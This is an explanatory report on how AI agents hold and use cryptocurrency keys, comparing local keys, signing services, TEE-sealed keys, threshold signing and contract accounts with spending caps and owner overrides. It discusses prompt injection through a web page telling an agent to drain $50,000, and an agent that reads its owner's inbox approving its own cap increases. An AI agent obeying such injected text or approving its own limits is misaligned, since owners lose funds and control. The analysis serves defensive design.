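# Software agents that hold their own cryptographic keys: custody, continuity and irrecoverable control

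## Keys, wallets and what it means for software to hold them

Some software agents can own and spend money. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions with tools. It owns money by holding a private key, a secret number that authorises payments on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in sync. Whoever has the number can spend the money. No bank checks who is asking, and usually no bank can reverse the payment. Developers have given keys to a growing number of agents, and in a few cases have ensured that no person can read the key.

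### Keys, signatures and addresses

An account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, starts with a private key, which is a random number 64 hexadecimal characters long. A program generates this key, computes a public key from it, and then shortens the public key to an address. According to the ethereum.org guide *Ethereum accounts*, the program does this by taking a hash of the public key (a fixed-length digest), keeping the last 20 bytes and putting 0x in front. The address works like an account number and is safe to share. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* creates an account in one line of code and notes that there is no registration process.

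To pay someone, the owner's software writes a short message stating the amount and the recipient's address, then combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature against the message and the sender's address, but producing it requires the private key. Changing one digit of the amount makes the signature invalid. Each message also includes a counter, called a nonce, so that a recipient cannot submit the same signed payment twice.

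A wallet is any software, hardware or contract that stores or uses a private key and sends the signed messages, while the balances stay on the ledger. A private key differs from the access keys that programs normally carry. A company that lets a program query its weather service can narrow or cancel that access. Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that possession of a private key is enough to confer control, which makes the key a "bearer asset", closer to cash than to a permission.

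The scheme is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from its public key. That looked safe against ordinary computers until December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, guessed that the weaknesses affect the curve behind Ethereum and Bitcoin signatures. Its keys are 256 bits long, and the best public attack needs about 2^128 steps. In a post that appears in The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026), Drake suggested, in what he called speculation, that an attack taking 2^(256/3) steps, or about 2^85, might now exist. Several blockchains are in any case hurrying to replace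 their signature schemes. An agent's account may therefore soon need a new kind of key, and some person or program will have to be able to make the switch.

### One payment, from decision to confirmation

Suppose an agent is compiling a market report and needs a dataset that a website sells for ten cents. The site charges through x402, an open standard for paying per web request, and accepts USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the US dollar. Coinbase's *How it works* sets out the exchange, which runs roughly like this:

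1. The agent's program requests the dataset.
2. The server answers with a price, an address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the program repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks whether it is valid.
5. The server prepares the dataset and asks the facilitator to settle, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
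6. The facilitator reports the result, and the server hands over the data.

Only step 3 commits the agent's money. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator holds no funds and only broadcasts what the payer has already signed. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes the signature as covering a single transfer of a specific amount.

The facilitator submits the agent's signed payment to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold assets and release them under fixed rules. USDC is one such contract. It keeps a list of balances, checks the agent's signature and moves ten cents from one balance to another. A contract has an address like any other account but no private key, because only its code controls it.

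If the payment settles on Ethereum itself, it waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, puts it into a block. A new block comes about every 12 seconds. The block becomes final only after two rounds of voting, in which validators holding at least two-thirds of the staked ether (the deposits that validators put at risk) must agree. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to speed this up, calculates that the average payment waits about 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. A round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, so two rounds take 768 seconds, and the average payment arrives halfway through a round, which adds another 192. After that, attackers who finalised a conflicting history would forfeit at least a third of all staked ether, or almost 13 million ETH. Many businesses accept a payment well before this point and bear the small risk.

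A bank can undo a mistaken transfer because it keeps the ledger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a blockchain to a bulletin board that anyone can add to and nobody can erase. A signed transfer therefore stands even if the payer signed it by mistake. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000.

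There are exceptions. Circle and Tether can freeze their own tokens, though not ether in the same account, and do so when sanctions authorities ask, as Allen and colleagues note. Exchanges can refuse to turn a customer's tokens into ordinary money. The people who run a blockchain can also, in principle, agree to rewrite it. Marino and Juels count at least one such rollback on Ethereum, while Edgington writes that it has never happened there. They probably disagree over the 2016 rescue of funds taken from an investment contract called The DAO, when most participants adopted new software that moved the money without erasing any earlier block. Either way, an agent's operator trying to recover $450,000 cannot count on a rollback.

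### Where the key sits in an agent

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot sign anything by itself. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. The model replies with its reasoning and the name of a tool, such as "pay", with an address and an amount. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, repeating this cycle until the task is done.

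An agent's key can be stored in several places. The worst is the text that the model reads, because anyone who can get the model to repeat that text then has the key. More often the key is in a file or in the memory of the surrounding program, which signs the payment when the model outputs a payment request. The key can also be kept outside the agent. Fireblocks describes a paying agent that signs through a vault service that does not release the raw keys, and other designs split the signing power among several parties (threshold signing).

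Moving the key further from the model protects the key but does much less to protect the money. A tricked model will request a bad payment in the same format as a good one, and a remote vault will sign it, just as software using a local key file would, unless the vault enforces its own limits.

The program surrounding the model holds the key, or the means of using it, so "the agent holds the key" is imprecise. An operator can replace the model with a newer one without changing the account.

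### Trusted hardware and what it proves

Whoever runs an ordinary machine can read everything in its memory, including any key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to prevent this by isolating a program so that even the operating system cannot inspect or tamper with it. Most phones contain one to protect data such as the face template that unlocks the device, and server chips from Intel and AMD now offer them too.

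Outsiders cannot see into the TEE either, but remote attestation lets them check what it is running. The hardware signs a statement that ties a program's output to a fingerprint of its code. If the program begins by picking a random private key, and its first output is the matching address, the statement ties that address to that exact program. An outsider with the source code can compute its fingerprint, compare it with the one in the statement, and read the code to make sure that it contains no command for exporting the key. A program can therefore create a key that no person has ever seen, and outsiders can verify this.

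Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code behaves well. Allen and colleagues stress that a verifier has to know what the fingerprint stands for, since an agent with secret code can prove only that some program ran correctly. Publishing the code is of limited help for agents built on language models. Its central instruction is in effect to query the model and act on the answer, and nobody can tell from that instruction what the model will answer, so an agent with a genuine attestation can still make a foolish payment.

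The hardware also has limits. In *The Agent Economy*, a proposal for agents as independent economic actors, Xu (2026) says an attestation can prove that the code matches an expected fingerprint, that the environment is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys were not exposed. The last claim is too strong. TEEs defend against hostile software, but Allen and colleagues explain that current server designs gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. This matters here because the person the TEE is supposed to shut out may have physical access to the machine. Users must also trust the manufacturer, whose system could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. Implementation mistakes can also expose keys. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone.

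### Five powers

"Control" of an agent's money covers at least five separate powers.

- Using the key means getting signatures out of it, and so spending.
- Reading it means learning the number itself. A reader can make a copy, and a copy works anywhere.
- Replacing it means putting a new key in charge of the same account. Ordinary Ethereum accounts do not allow this, because the address comes from the key. The owner can only move the assets to a new address, which takes a signature from the old key. (Contract accounts, which are wallets in the form of smart contracts, can allow it.)
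- Revoking it means ending the agent's power to sign for the account.
- Stopping the program means killing the process or cutting the power.

Control over an agent's keys and control over whether it runs are often separate, though people who say that an operator "controls" an agent tend to assume they go together. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites an agent called tee_hee_he as a demonstration of exclusive custody: a trusted execution environment (TEE) held the keys to the agent's wallet and accounts, and even its developers could not access them throughout the run. But a TEE does not guarantee that a program keeps running, so the operator of such a machine can still shut the agent down despite being unable to spend its money.

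Suppose an agent's key sits in a plain file on a server. The operator sees odd payments leaving the account and shuts the program down within a minute. This stops the payments if the agent was making them, but not if a thief is making them with a copy of the file. The operator can read and use the key and stop the agent, but the account offers no way to cancel the key. The operator can only use the same key to move the remaining funds to a new address before the thief takes them.

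### Lost keys and sealed keys

Control of an asset is irrecoverable when no party can restore or revoke it. This can happen in two very different ways.

A lost key is one that nobody can use, for instance because the only copy was on a disk that failed. The balance stays publicly visible on the ledger but never moves again, so the harm is limited to the value of the account. A sealed key is one that only the agent's program can use. The program can spend the balance at any time, and no person can direct or forbid the spending, so the harm depends on what the program does.

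If a sealed key exists only inside one TEE and the machine stops running for good, nobody can sign with that key again. The operator can therefore make the agent's money unspendable by permanently shutting the machine down, and an operator who hopes for a share of that money has a reason to leave it on.

Both conditions look worse if the signature schemes are weakening. Moving assets to a safer kind of account requires a signature from the old key. That is impossible if the key is lost, and if the key is sealed, it is possible only if the program already has a way to make the move or can work one out. techAU's *Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet crypto* makes the related point about Bitcoin that the coins most exposed to a break belong to people who may never be able to upgrade them. If someone learned to compute private keys from public ones, they could take such assets while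 the owners still could not move them.

### Why give an agent a key

The most common reason is access. Banks ask for a passport or social security number, and Xu observes that an agent has neither, whereas anyone or anything that can generate a key pair can transact without approval. Another reason is cost. A card processor that charges at least $0.30 makes a payment of a tenth of a cent pointless, and agents buying single database lookups might make many payments of that size.

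This argument is weaker for an agent that works on somebody's behalf. Marino and Juels list several products, including ones from Visa and Mastercard, that let agents make purchases for consumers through existing payment networks. Allen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of agents paying in cryptocurrency, say its advocates have shown that it can work but have not yet shown quantitatively that it beats the centralised alternatives. Not needing identity documents matters most when no person is willing to take responsibility for the agent, and that unwillingness may itself be a reason for concern.

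The other reason is credible independence from the operator, which a bank account does not provide. For example, an agent might hold the stakes in a bet between strangers. As long as its operator can read the key, the strangers have to trust the operator, whatever code the agent runs. If only an attested program can sign, they can examine the program instead. Allen and colleagues similarly describe a TEE as a replacement for a promise to run certain code verbatim.

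An agent that only needs access to funds can share its key with its operator without losing anything. If the agent is to be independent, its operator must be unable to move the funds, so the operator also cannot rescue them when the agent gets an amount wrong by a factor of several thousand.

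## Ways to let an agent sign transactions

Developers have five main ways to connect an agent to a private key. They can store the key on the agent's own machine, put it behind a signing service, seal it in a TEE together with the agent, split it among several parties, or make the account a smart contract that gives the agent a limited key of its own. Many products combine two or more of these.

To compare these methods, suppose an agent manages $50,000 for its owner. An attacker could hide an instruction in a web page the agent reads, telling it to send the whole sum to the attacker's address, and the model could obey. This attack is called prompt injection. A thief could also break into the machine and steal the key.

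### A key on the agent's own machine

The developer generates a key and saves it in a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program at startup). The agent's program loads the key and signs whatever payment the model requests. Crossmint's *The AI Agent Wallet Problem* (2025) recommends this for development but not for platforms that host other people's agents. (Crossmint sells a competing design.) Ledger Insights' *MoonPay opensources wallet standard for AI agents with help from PayPal, Ethereum* reports that developers also pass keys as program arguments, which can appear in logs or in the text that the model reads.

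The payments company MoonPay (2026) released the Open Wallet Standard in March 2026, with contributions from more than 15 organisations, including PayPal and the Ethereum Foundation. The agent's program never handles the key directly. It calls a library that decrypts the key, signs the transaction, wipes the key from memory and returns only the signature. This keeps the key out of logs and the model's text. But the library runs in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who can inspect that process's memory during signing can still take the key. Ledger Insights notes that the specification states this risk.

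Encrypted storage on the same machine protects a key less well when the agent can run commands. Ekubo's *Security and privacy*, the documentation of a desktop wallet, explains that on Linux any program with the user's privileges can read the secrets in an unlocked keyring, the system's password store. An agent that can run shell commands is such a program, so an attacker could use a web page to trick it into revealing the key itself instead of making a payment.

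The operator and anyone else with administrator access to the machine can use the account key, read it and stop the program, but nobody can replace or revoke the key. The Open Wallet Standard's *ows-lib 1.4.2* lists commands that let an owner issue a separate access key to each agent and revoke it later. Revoking an access key cuts off requests made through the library, but a thief with a copy of the account key can sign without the library. In the example, the agent loses all $50,000 in one payment unless the owner has set a policy that blocks the payment.

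### A signing service that the agent calls

The key can instead sit on another machine that signs on request. The wallet maker MetaMask published a reference architecture for this, MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), which uses two keys. The account key controls the money, and the agent key only proves who is asking. A payment goes as follows:

1. The agent's program describes the payment and signs the request with the agent key.
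2. The service passes the request into a TEE that has no network connection and no storage of its own.
3. Code in the TEE verifies the agent key's signature and compares the payment with the owner's policy.
4. If the payment passes, the code signs it with the account key and returns the signature.

The main advantage is the policy. MetaMask suggests limits on value and frequency, an allowlist of the only contracts and tokens the agent may use, a dry run before signing, and human approval for unusual payments. It argues that such rules may add little for an ordinary user but are more useful for an agent, which is more likely to hallucinate and behave unpredictably.

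The exchange Coinbase runs a similar service. Coinbase's *Security* says that private keys never leave the TEE unencrypted and that even administrators cannot log in to it. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that supplies the hardware, says the keys are also isolated from Coinbase's own infrastructure. But the developer authorises payments with a credential called a Wallet Secret, so a thief would target that rather than the TEE. The developer is still better off than if a local key were stolen, because they can delete the Wallet Secret and generate a new one while keeping the same account.

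This kind of revocation works only if the account key has never left the service. MetaMask's architecture includes an export function that returns the account key in encrypted form, which the agent key can decrypt. If the owner's policy permits exports, a thief with the agent key can obtain the account key and spend without limits. The service also keeps the encrypted account key in a database outside the TEE, so a thief who copied both the database and the agent key could get the account key without the export function. An owner would do well to guard the agent key almost as carefully as the account key.

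Some companies call such wallets self-custody, which normally means holding the key oneself. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", though the keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and Coinbase blocks transfers to sanctioned addresses. If the TEE works as described, Coinbase cannot read the key, but it still has considerable control over the wallet because the agent cannot spend without Coinbase's service.

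The signer can also be a device in a person's hand. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, launched a toolkit called Agent Stack on July 16, 2026 (The Block, *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions*, 2026). The agent drafts a transaction and queues it, and the owner reads it on the device's screen and approves or rejects it. Ledger says that a compromised agent can request a signature but cannot get one without the owner's approval. The $50,000 is then safe as long as the owner reads the screen carefully every time. Because the agent has to wait for a person, this method suits a weekly purchase of $200 in bitcoin much better than a thousand payments of a tenth of a cent.

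### A key sealed in with the agent

An agent's program can also run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), generate its own key there and sign its own payments, so there is no credential outside it for a thief to steal. With the signing service, the TEE protects the key while the agent runs elsewhere.

The protection a TEE offers depends on who created the key. A post on the Ethereum research forum, *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, describes a setup where the user supplies the key and stores it in the TEE. This protects the user against a hostile server, but the user may have kept a copy, so other people have no assurance that the user can't also sign with it.

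When the program generates the key itself, nobody else can read or use it without breaking the trusted execution environment (TEE), and nobody can replace or revoke it unless the developers wrote a function to do so. Whoever runs the machine can still stop the program. If they stop it permanently, nobody can move the money unless a key derivation service can issue the key again.

The design does not protect against the web page, because the program signs any payment the model requests. Developers can write spending limits into the sealed program, and outsiders can check them in the published code, but nobody can then relax the limits if they turn out to be too tight.

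Large models need more computing power than many TEEs offer, so a program sealed in a TEE may query a model on another company's servers. Whoever controls those servers can then influence what the program signs without access to the key.

### Splitting the key

Threshold signing builds on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret into shares. In a 2-of-3 split, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three people gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can recover the secret, because two points are enough to redraw the line.

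The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Let the secret be 7 and choose a random slope, say 5. The line is

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

and the shares are

- f(1) = 12, giving (1, 12)
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 0, giving (2, 0)
- f(3) = 22, which leaves 5, giving (3, 5).

Suppose the holders of (1, 12) and (3, 5) meet. Their y-values differ by 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, over a distance of 2, so the slope is 10/2 = 5. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, f(0) = 12 − 5 = 7. A holder who has only (1, 12) learns nothing about the secret, because each possible value from 0 to 16 fits exactly one line through that point. Real keys use a prime of about 2^256, and a 3-of-5 split uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

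Shamir's method is good for backups but awkward for an agent that pays many times a day. For each signature, somebody has to collect two shares and rebuild the key on one machine, where an attacker could steal it. With threshold signing, the holders produce a signature together without ever assembling the key.

The secret key is a weighted sum of the shares, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 17. For the holders at x = 1 and x = 3, the weights are 10 and 8. The first holder computes 10 × 12 = 120, which leaves 1, and the second computes 8 × 5 = 40, which leaves 6. These pieces add up to the key, 7, but the holders never add them. To make a Schnorr signature, a signer picks a fresh random number r, derives a number e from the message, and publishes s = r + e × key. Suppose e is 2 and the two holders pick 4 and 9 as their random numbers. They publish 4 + 2 × 1 = 6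 and 9 + 2 × 6 = 21, which leaves 4, and these add up to 10. A single signer with the whole key and r = 4 + 9 = 13 would get 13 + 2 × 7 = 27, which also leaves 10. The signature is therefore the same, and the random numbers have hidden each holder's piece from the other.

Ordinary Ethereum accounts use a different scheme, ECDSA, whose formula multiplies two secret numbers, so the holders cannot simply add their results and need extra rounds of messages. MetaMask puts the delay at four to five seconds with five machines, and rejected threshold signing for its agent wallets for that reason. Coinbase used to split each key between itself and the developer, but its *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* presents signing in a TEE as the replacement.

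*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* proposes running several copies of the agent on different servers, each with one share of the key. The copies agree on a payment and then sign it jointly, so a thief has to break into enough servers to reach the threshold. The user first creates the whole key and then splits it, so the full key exists briefly on the user's device. Other schemes avoid this by having the holders generate their shares jointly.

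But several copies of one agent are poor protection against the web page. They run the same model and may well read the same page, so whatever fools one will probably fool the rest. They can also disagree for no good reason, since a model's output varies between runs even on identical input, as Algithami points out. Giving the shares to parties that do different jobs makes more sense. The agent might hold one, a server that checks payments against a policy another, and the owner a third, stored offline. The agent and the server sign routine payments. If the agent misbehaves, the owner and the server refuse to sign with it, which leaves it one share short, and together they move the money elsewhere.

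Coinbase's *Wallet Types* warns that splitting the key in the older split-key wallets does not protect the developer's login or API keys, and that a thief with those could still reach the funds.

### An account with its own rules

In all the designs so far, a valid signature from the account's key is enough to move the money, so any limits depend on software that runs before signing. A contract account enforces the limits on the blockchain instead. The account is a smart contract whose code sets what each key may do. The owner holds a key with full powers, and the agent holds one with narrow powers.

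Ethereum developers call this account abstraction. The main standard is ERC-4337, which Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *EIP-4337*, designed so that it would need no change to Ethereum itself. OpenZeppelin, which publishes code libraries for smart contracts, describes it as widely adopted. For an agent's payment it works like this:

1. The agent's program writes a UserOperation, a message that names the account, the action and the fee, and signs it with the agent key.
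2. A bundler, a service that collects such messages, tests whether the operation is valid and will pay its fee, and packs it with others into one ordinary transaction.
3. The transaction goes to a shared contract called the EntryPoint, which calls the agent's account to check the signature.
4. If the signature is good, the EntryPoint calls the account again to carry out the payment. The account's code can reject it if it exceeds the agent key's limits.

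The account's code can check signatures in any way its developers choose, so an owner can replace a key or switch signature schemes without moving the money to a new address.

ERC-4337 needs a contract account from the start, but the later *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets an ordinary account behave like one. The owner signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the account then runs that contract's code. The owner can then issue sub-keys, such as one that may spend at most 1% of the balance per day. The account keeps running the code until the owner signs another authorisation that names either a different contract or the zero address, which restores an ordinary account.

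The contract's code has unrestricted access to the account, so a badly written contract can give an attacker nearly full control of it. Buterin and colleagues also warn that an observer could set up the account with the observer's own keys just after the switch, unless the contract requires the original key to sign the setup. The original key also keeps its full power, so if it is still in a file on the agent's machine, anyone who reads that file can bypass the limits on the sub-key. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes a way to disable the original key permanently and leave control to the contract's code.

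A key that an owner issues for a limited task and time is often called a session key. ERC-7715, a proposed Ethereum standard, defines how an application or agent asks an owner's wallet for permission to act within set limits. The request names an account for the agent to use, an allowance and, optionally, an expiry date, and the wallet displays it for the owner's approval. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of a permission to spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. The agent's session account holds no tokens, so a thief who stole its key could take about 300 USDC over the month, or less if the owner noticed and revoked the permission. The standard does not specify how the wallet enforces the limits, and it states that users must trust their wallet software to do so.

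Some contract accounts let the owner override the agent but don't limit how much the agent can spend. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a wallet that stores the owner's address and the agent's public key. It is a developer preview and has not yet had a formal audit. The owner can withdraw the funds, change the agent's key, or revoke it by setting it to zero. Until the owner does so, the agent controls the entire balance, and TON advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose. With no spending limit, the $50,000 would be gone before the owner could react.

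### What a spending cap is worth

Now give the agent's key a cap of $200 a day and suppose that the owner revokes it within three daily windows. If B is the balance, c the cap and n the number of windows in which the attacker can spend, then

maximum loss = min(B, c × n) = min($50,000, $200 × 3) = $600.

That is 1.2% of the balance. If nobody ever revoked the key, the attacker would need 250 days to empty the account.

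MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* describes an allowance that resets at the start of each period. If a $200 daily allowance resets at midnight, an attacker can take $200 at 11:59 on Monday night, another $200 a minute later, and a third $200 at the next midnight. The attacker has then taken three days' allowance in 24 hours and one minute. Under a rolling limit, which counts everything spent in the previous 24 hours, stealing the same $600 takes at least 48 hours.

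The bound also holds only if the agent cannot change the cap. In MetaMask's wallet for agents, the owner must approve through a second channel any increase in the limit or switch to Beast Mode, a setting with no limit, according to MetaMask's *Trading modes*. For some users that channel is a link sent by email. An agent that can read its owner's inbox, as many assistants can, might be able to approve its own request. Coinbase offers a cap per session, which bounds the total loss only if the agent cannot start new sessions. The agent logs in with a code sent by email, so an agent with access to that inbox might be able to start them itself.

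Finally, the cap has to count every way money can leave the account. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* lists some gaps in its rolling limit. The count can be imprecise for transactions that do not pass through MetaMask's servers, and it leaves out signed messages such as those for Permit2, a contract that lets other people withdraw tokens from an account if they have its owner's signature. A deceived agent might sign such a message and stay under its cap while someone else withdraws thousands of dollars. Other checks, such as MetaMask's scan for malicious transactions, may catch this, but the cap alone no longer guarantees the $600 bound.

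### Should the owner keep an override?

Most wallet makers think an agent should have only delegated authority, which its owner can limit and withdraw. Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) argues that language models are useful because they are unpredictable enough to find solutions nobody programmed, so it is a mistake to rely on the model to obey spending rules. Ledger wants ordinary code or secure hardware outside the model to enforce the rules, and a person to decide anything the rules do not cover. Ledger sells such hardware, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) uses economics to reach a similar view, which it calls "bounded autonomy". Gong argues that a financial agent is valuable because it widens the range of actions people can safely delegate, and that giving the agent more freedom is worthwhile only as far as it helps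 do this.

This seems right for an agent that works for its owner, because the owner bears the losses and nobody else is worse off if the owner can step in.

An owner key that can withdraw everything is unsuitable when other people rely on the agent precisely because its owner cannot interfere. Strangers who want an agent to hold the stakes in a bet, for example, would have no use for one whose owner could take them. Crossmint comes close to conceding this. It recommends an owner key that can halt the agent, withdraw funds and change permissions, but when it discusses agents sealed in TEEs, it calls the owner's access a "backdoor".

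A contract can reduce the conflict by separating the owner's powers. It might let the owner freeze the agent but not withdraw funds, or return each stake to the person who paid it if the owner freezes the agent. This prevents theft, but an owner who is friends with the losing side could still freeze the agent just before it pays out. Spreading the override among several guardians or delaying it also helps.

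Another proposal removes the agent's key. In a reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, one participant suggests a contract that releases money only when it receives a mathematical proof that the agent's published code produced the payment. Strangers would then not need to trust an owner or a chip maker. According to the original post, such proofs are still very hard to compute for advanced models. The proof would also still be valid if the model had been deceived into making a bad payment.

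### The designs side by side

The table assumes that developers build each design as its documents describe. Analysis of the designs cannot show how often they do, and practice could differ widely even within a single product. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, an owner can keep the key in MetaMask's TEE with spending limits, or put a seed phrase (a list of words that encodes the key) on the agent's own machine, where those limits do not apply. The documents do not give the share of owners who choose each option. Algithami compares more than 20 systems on 13 features, including custody and recovery, but this comparison does not show how many developers turn those features on.

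| | Key on the agent's machine | Signing service | Key sealed in a TEE with the agent | Threshold signing, 2-of-3 | Contract account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use the key | The agent's program, the operator and anyone with a copy | Anyone with the agent's credential, within the policy | Only the agent's program | Any two holders together | The agent within its limits; the owner without limits |
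| Who can read it | The operator and the machine's administrators | Nobody, if the TEE holds and the policy forbids export | Nobody, if the TEE holds | Any two holders, by pooling shares | The owner reads the owner key; access to the agent key depends on its storage |
| Who can replace it | Nobody | Nobody, but the operator can replace the credential | Nobody, unless the code allows it | Nobody | The owner |
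| Who can revoke the agent's power to sign | Nobody | The operator or the service | Nobody, unless the code allows it | Any two holders, by refusing to sign | The owner |
| Who can stop the program | The operator | The operator | Whoever runs the machine | Each operator, for its own machine | The operator |
| What a thief must capture | One file | The agent's credential | The inside of the TEE | Two shares | The agent key for the capped amount; the owner key for everything |
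| Loss if the web page deceives an agent with $50,000 | Everything | Whatever the policy allows | Everything, unless the code sets limits | Everything, if two holders approve | At most $600, with the cap and revocation described above |

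## Keeping a key through restarts, upgrades and moves between machines

The operator of an agent that manages money for years will restart it, update its code and eventually move it to new hardware. If the key is in an ordinary file, the operator copies the file. If the agent generated the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), nobody has a copy, and the key has to survive these changes without anyone handling it.

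### Keys that depend on one chip

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so the program has to save its key to an ordinary disk, which the machine's owner can read. Intel's SGX, an older TEE design that isolates single programs, protects saved data by sealing it. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the program's identity, and the program uses this encryption key to encrypt its data before saving it. Fortanix, which makes software tools for SGX, says that only the exact same program on the exact same CPU can decrypt the data.

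Suppose the agent with $50,000 has sealed its wallet key this way and the processor fails. The operator can move the intact disk to an identical server running identical code, but the new chip derives a different sealing key, so the program cannot read the wallet key and the $50,000 can never be moved. Correcting a typo in the program would also leave the new version unable to read the key, though the operator could go back to the old version on the same chip.

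To get around the update problem, Intel lets a program seal its data to the authority that signed the program, so that other programs from the same signer can unseal it. The signer can then ship updates, but can also ship a program that unseals the wallet key and prints it. The data is still tied to the chip, since Intel's *Video Series* states that only the system that sealed the data can unseal it.

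Newer designs such as Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine instead of one program. *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, from the documentation of Cocoon, a network for confidential AI computing, describes how a TDX virtual machine can get a persistent key from an SGX program. The SGX program first checks that the request comes from the processor it runs on. The key survives a restart but not the loss of that processor.

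Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, also point out that nobody can change the root key in an SGX chip, so a chip that has leaked it once stays unsafe even after the manufacturer fixes the flaw. They add that earlier research mostly avoided the problem by running only programs that store nothing, which rules out a wallet.

### A key service in place of the chip

Their own system, dstack, is an open-source framework for running ordinary software in TEEs, developed at the company Phala Network. Programs get their keys from a separate key service, which itself runs in TEEs on several machines. When the agent's server fails and the operator starts the program on a new one, the process is roughly this:

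1. The hardware of the new machine measures the operating system and the agent's manifest, a file that describes the program and its settings, and signs an attestation.
2. The key service checks the attestation against Intel's certificates.
3. The service reads a smart contract that belongs to this agent and lists the code it may run and the machines that may run it.
4. If the code and the machine are both on the lists, the service derives the agent's key from a root key.
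5. It sends the key to the TEE over an encrypted channel.
6. The new machine decrypts the agent's stored data, and the agent resumes.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, a design for a wallet that several users or agents share, give the formula for step 4:

k_c = HMAC(k_root, c_id)

Here c_id is the application's identifier, k_root is the root key, and HMAC is a keyed hash. The same inputs always produce the same output, and nobody can compute the output without the root key. The service therefore doesn't have to store a key for each agent, and it can recompute the key if the agent's machine is destroyed.

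The service derives several keys. zkSecurity, which audited parts of dstack in 2025, lists one for the disk, one for secret settings and one for ECDSA signatures, the kind that ordinary Ethereum accounts use. An agent can use the derived signing key for its wallet. It can also generate a random key and keep it on the encrypted disk, but then somebody has to back up the disk.

Whether keys survive an update depends on what goes into the identifier. According to zkSecurity, dstack by default computes it from the manifest when the developer creates the application, and later updates leave it unchanged, so the derived keys should stay the same too. An earlier draft in Zhou and Yin's *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust* included a hash of the current code in the derivation, so every update changed every key. That is fine for encrypting a disk, but an agent that used such a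 key for an ordinary Ethereum account would get a new address with every bug fix and have to move all its assets each time.

Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* explains that changing any field in the manifest, even the setting that makes logs public, produces a new fingerprint, which the contract's owner must add to the list of allowed code before the program can start. The owner must also approve each new machine, unless the contract allows any machine. If the owner approves only one machine and then disappears, and that machine later fails, the key service can still compute the agent's key, but no other machine is allowed to receive it, so the money is as stuck as it would be with a failed chip.

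### Copies or shares of the root key

Anyone with the root key can compute the keys of all the agents that use the service, so the service must neither lose nor leak it. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways of storing it. In the first, one node generates the root key and sends a full copy to every other node whose attestation it has checked. The key survives as long as one node does, but a thief has to break into only one node to steal it. In the second, the nodes hold Shamir shares of the key. A thief must obtain as many shares as the threshold, and the service needs that many working nodes.

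Suppose each of five nodes is offline 10% of the time, independently of the others. If every node has a full copy of the root key, the service is unavailable only when all five are offline, which is 0.001% of the time. With a 3-of-5 split, it is short of shares about 0.9% of the time. If a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into each node, the chance of getting the root key is 4.9% with full copies and about 0.001% when three shares are needed. The last figure is surely too optimistic, because the nodes run the same code on similar chips and a flaw that opens one probably opens the others.

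Splitting the root key also does little to protect an agent's own key once the service has sent it to the agent's TEE. The TEE holds that key whole, so a thief who breaks into the agent's machine doesn't need any shares to steal it.

Customers may not yet be able to use the version that splits the root key. Zhou and colleagues write that they have developed both versions, but Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees*, which covers the company's cloud version of dstack, calls the root key "currently a single point of trust" and lists splitting it as a future plan. Anyone who entrusts money to an agent there should probably assume that one broken TEE could expose every agent's key. *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, which predates dstack, proposed a split design that would tolerate the failure of up to a third of the nodes. It also noted that Phala's network at the time replaced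 keys only in catastrophes, and did so by hand.

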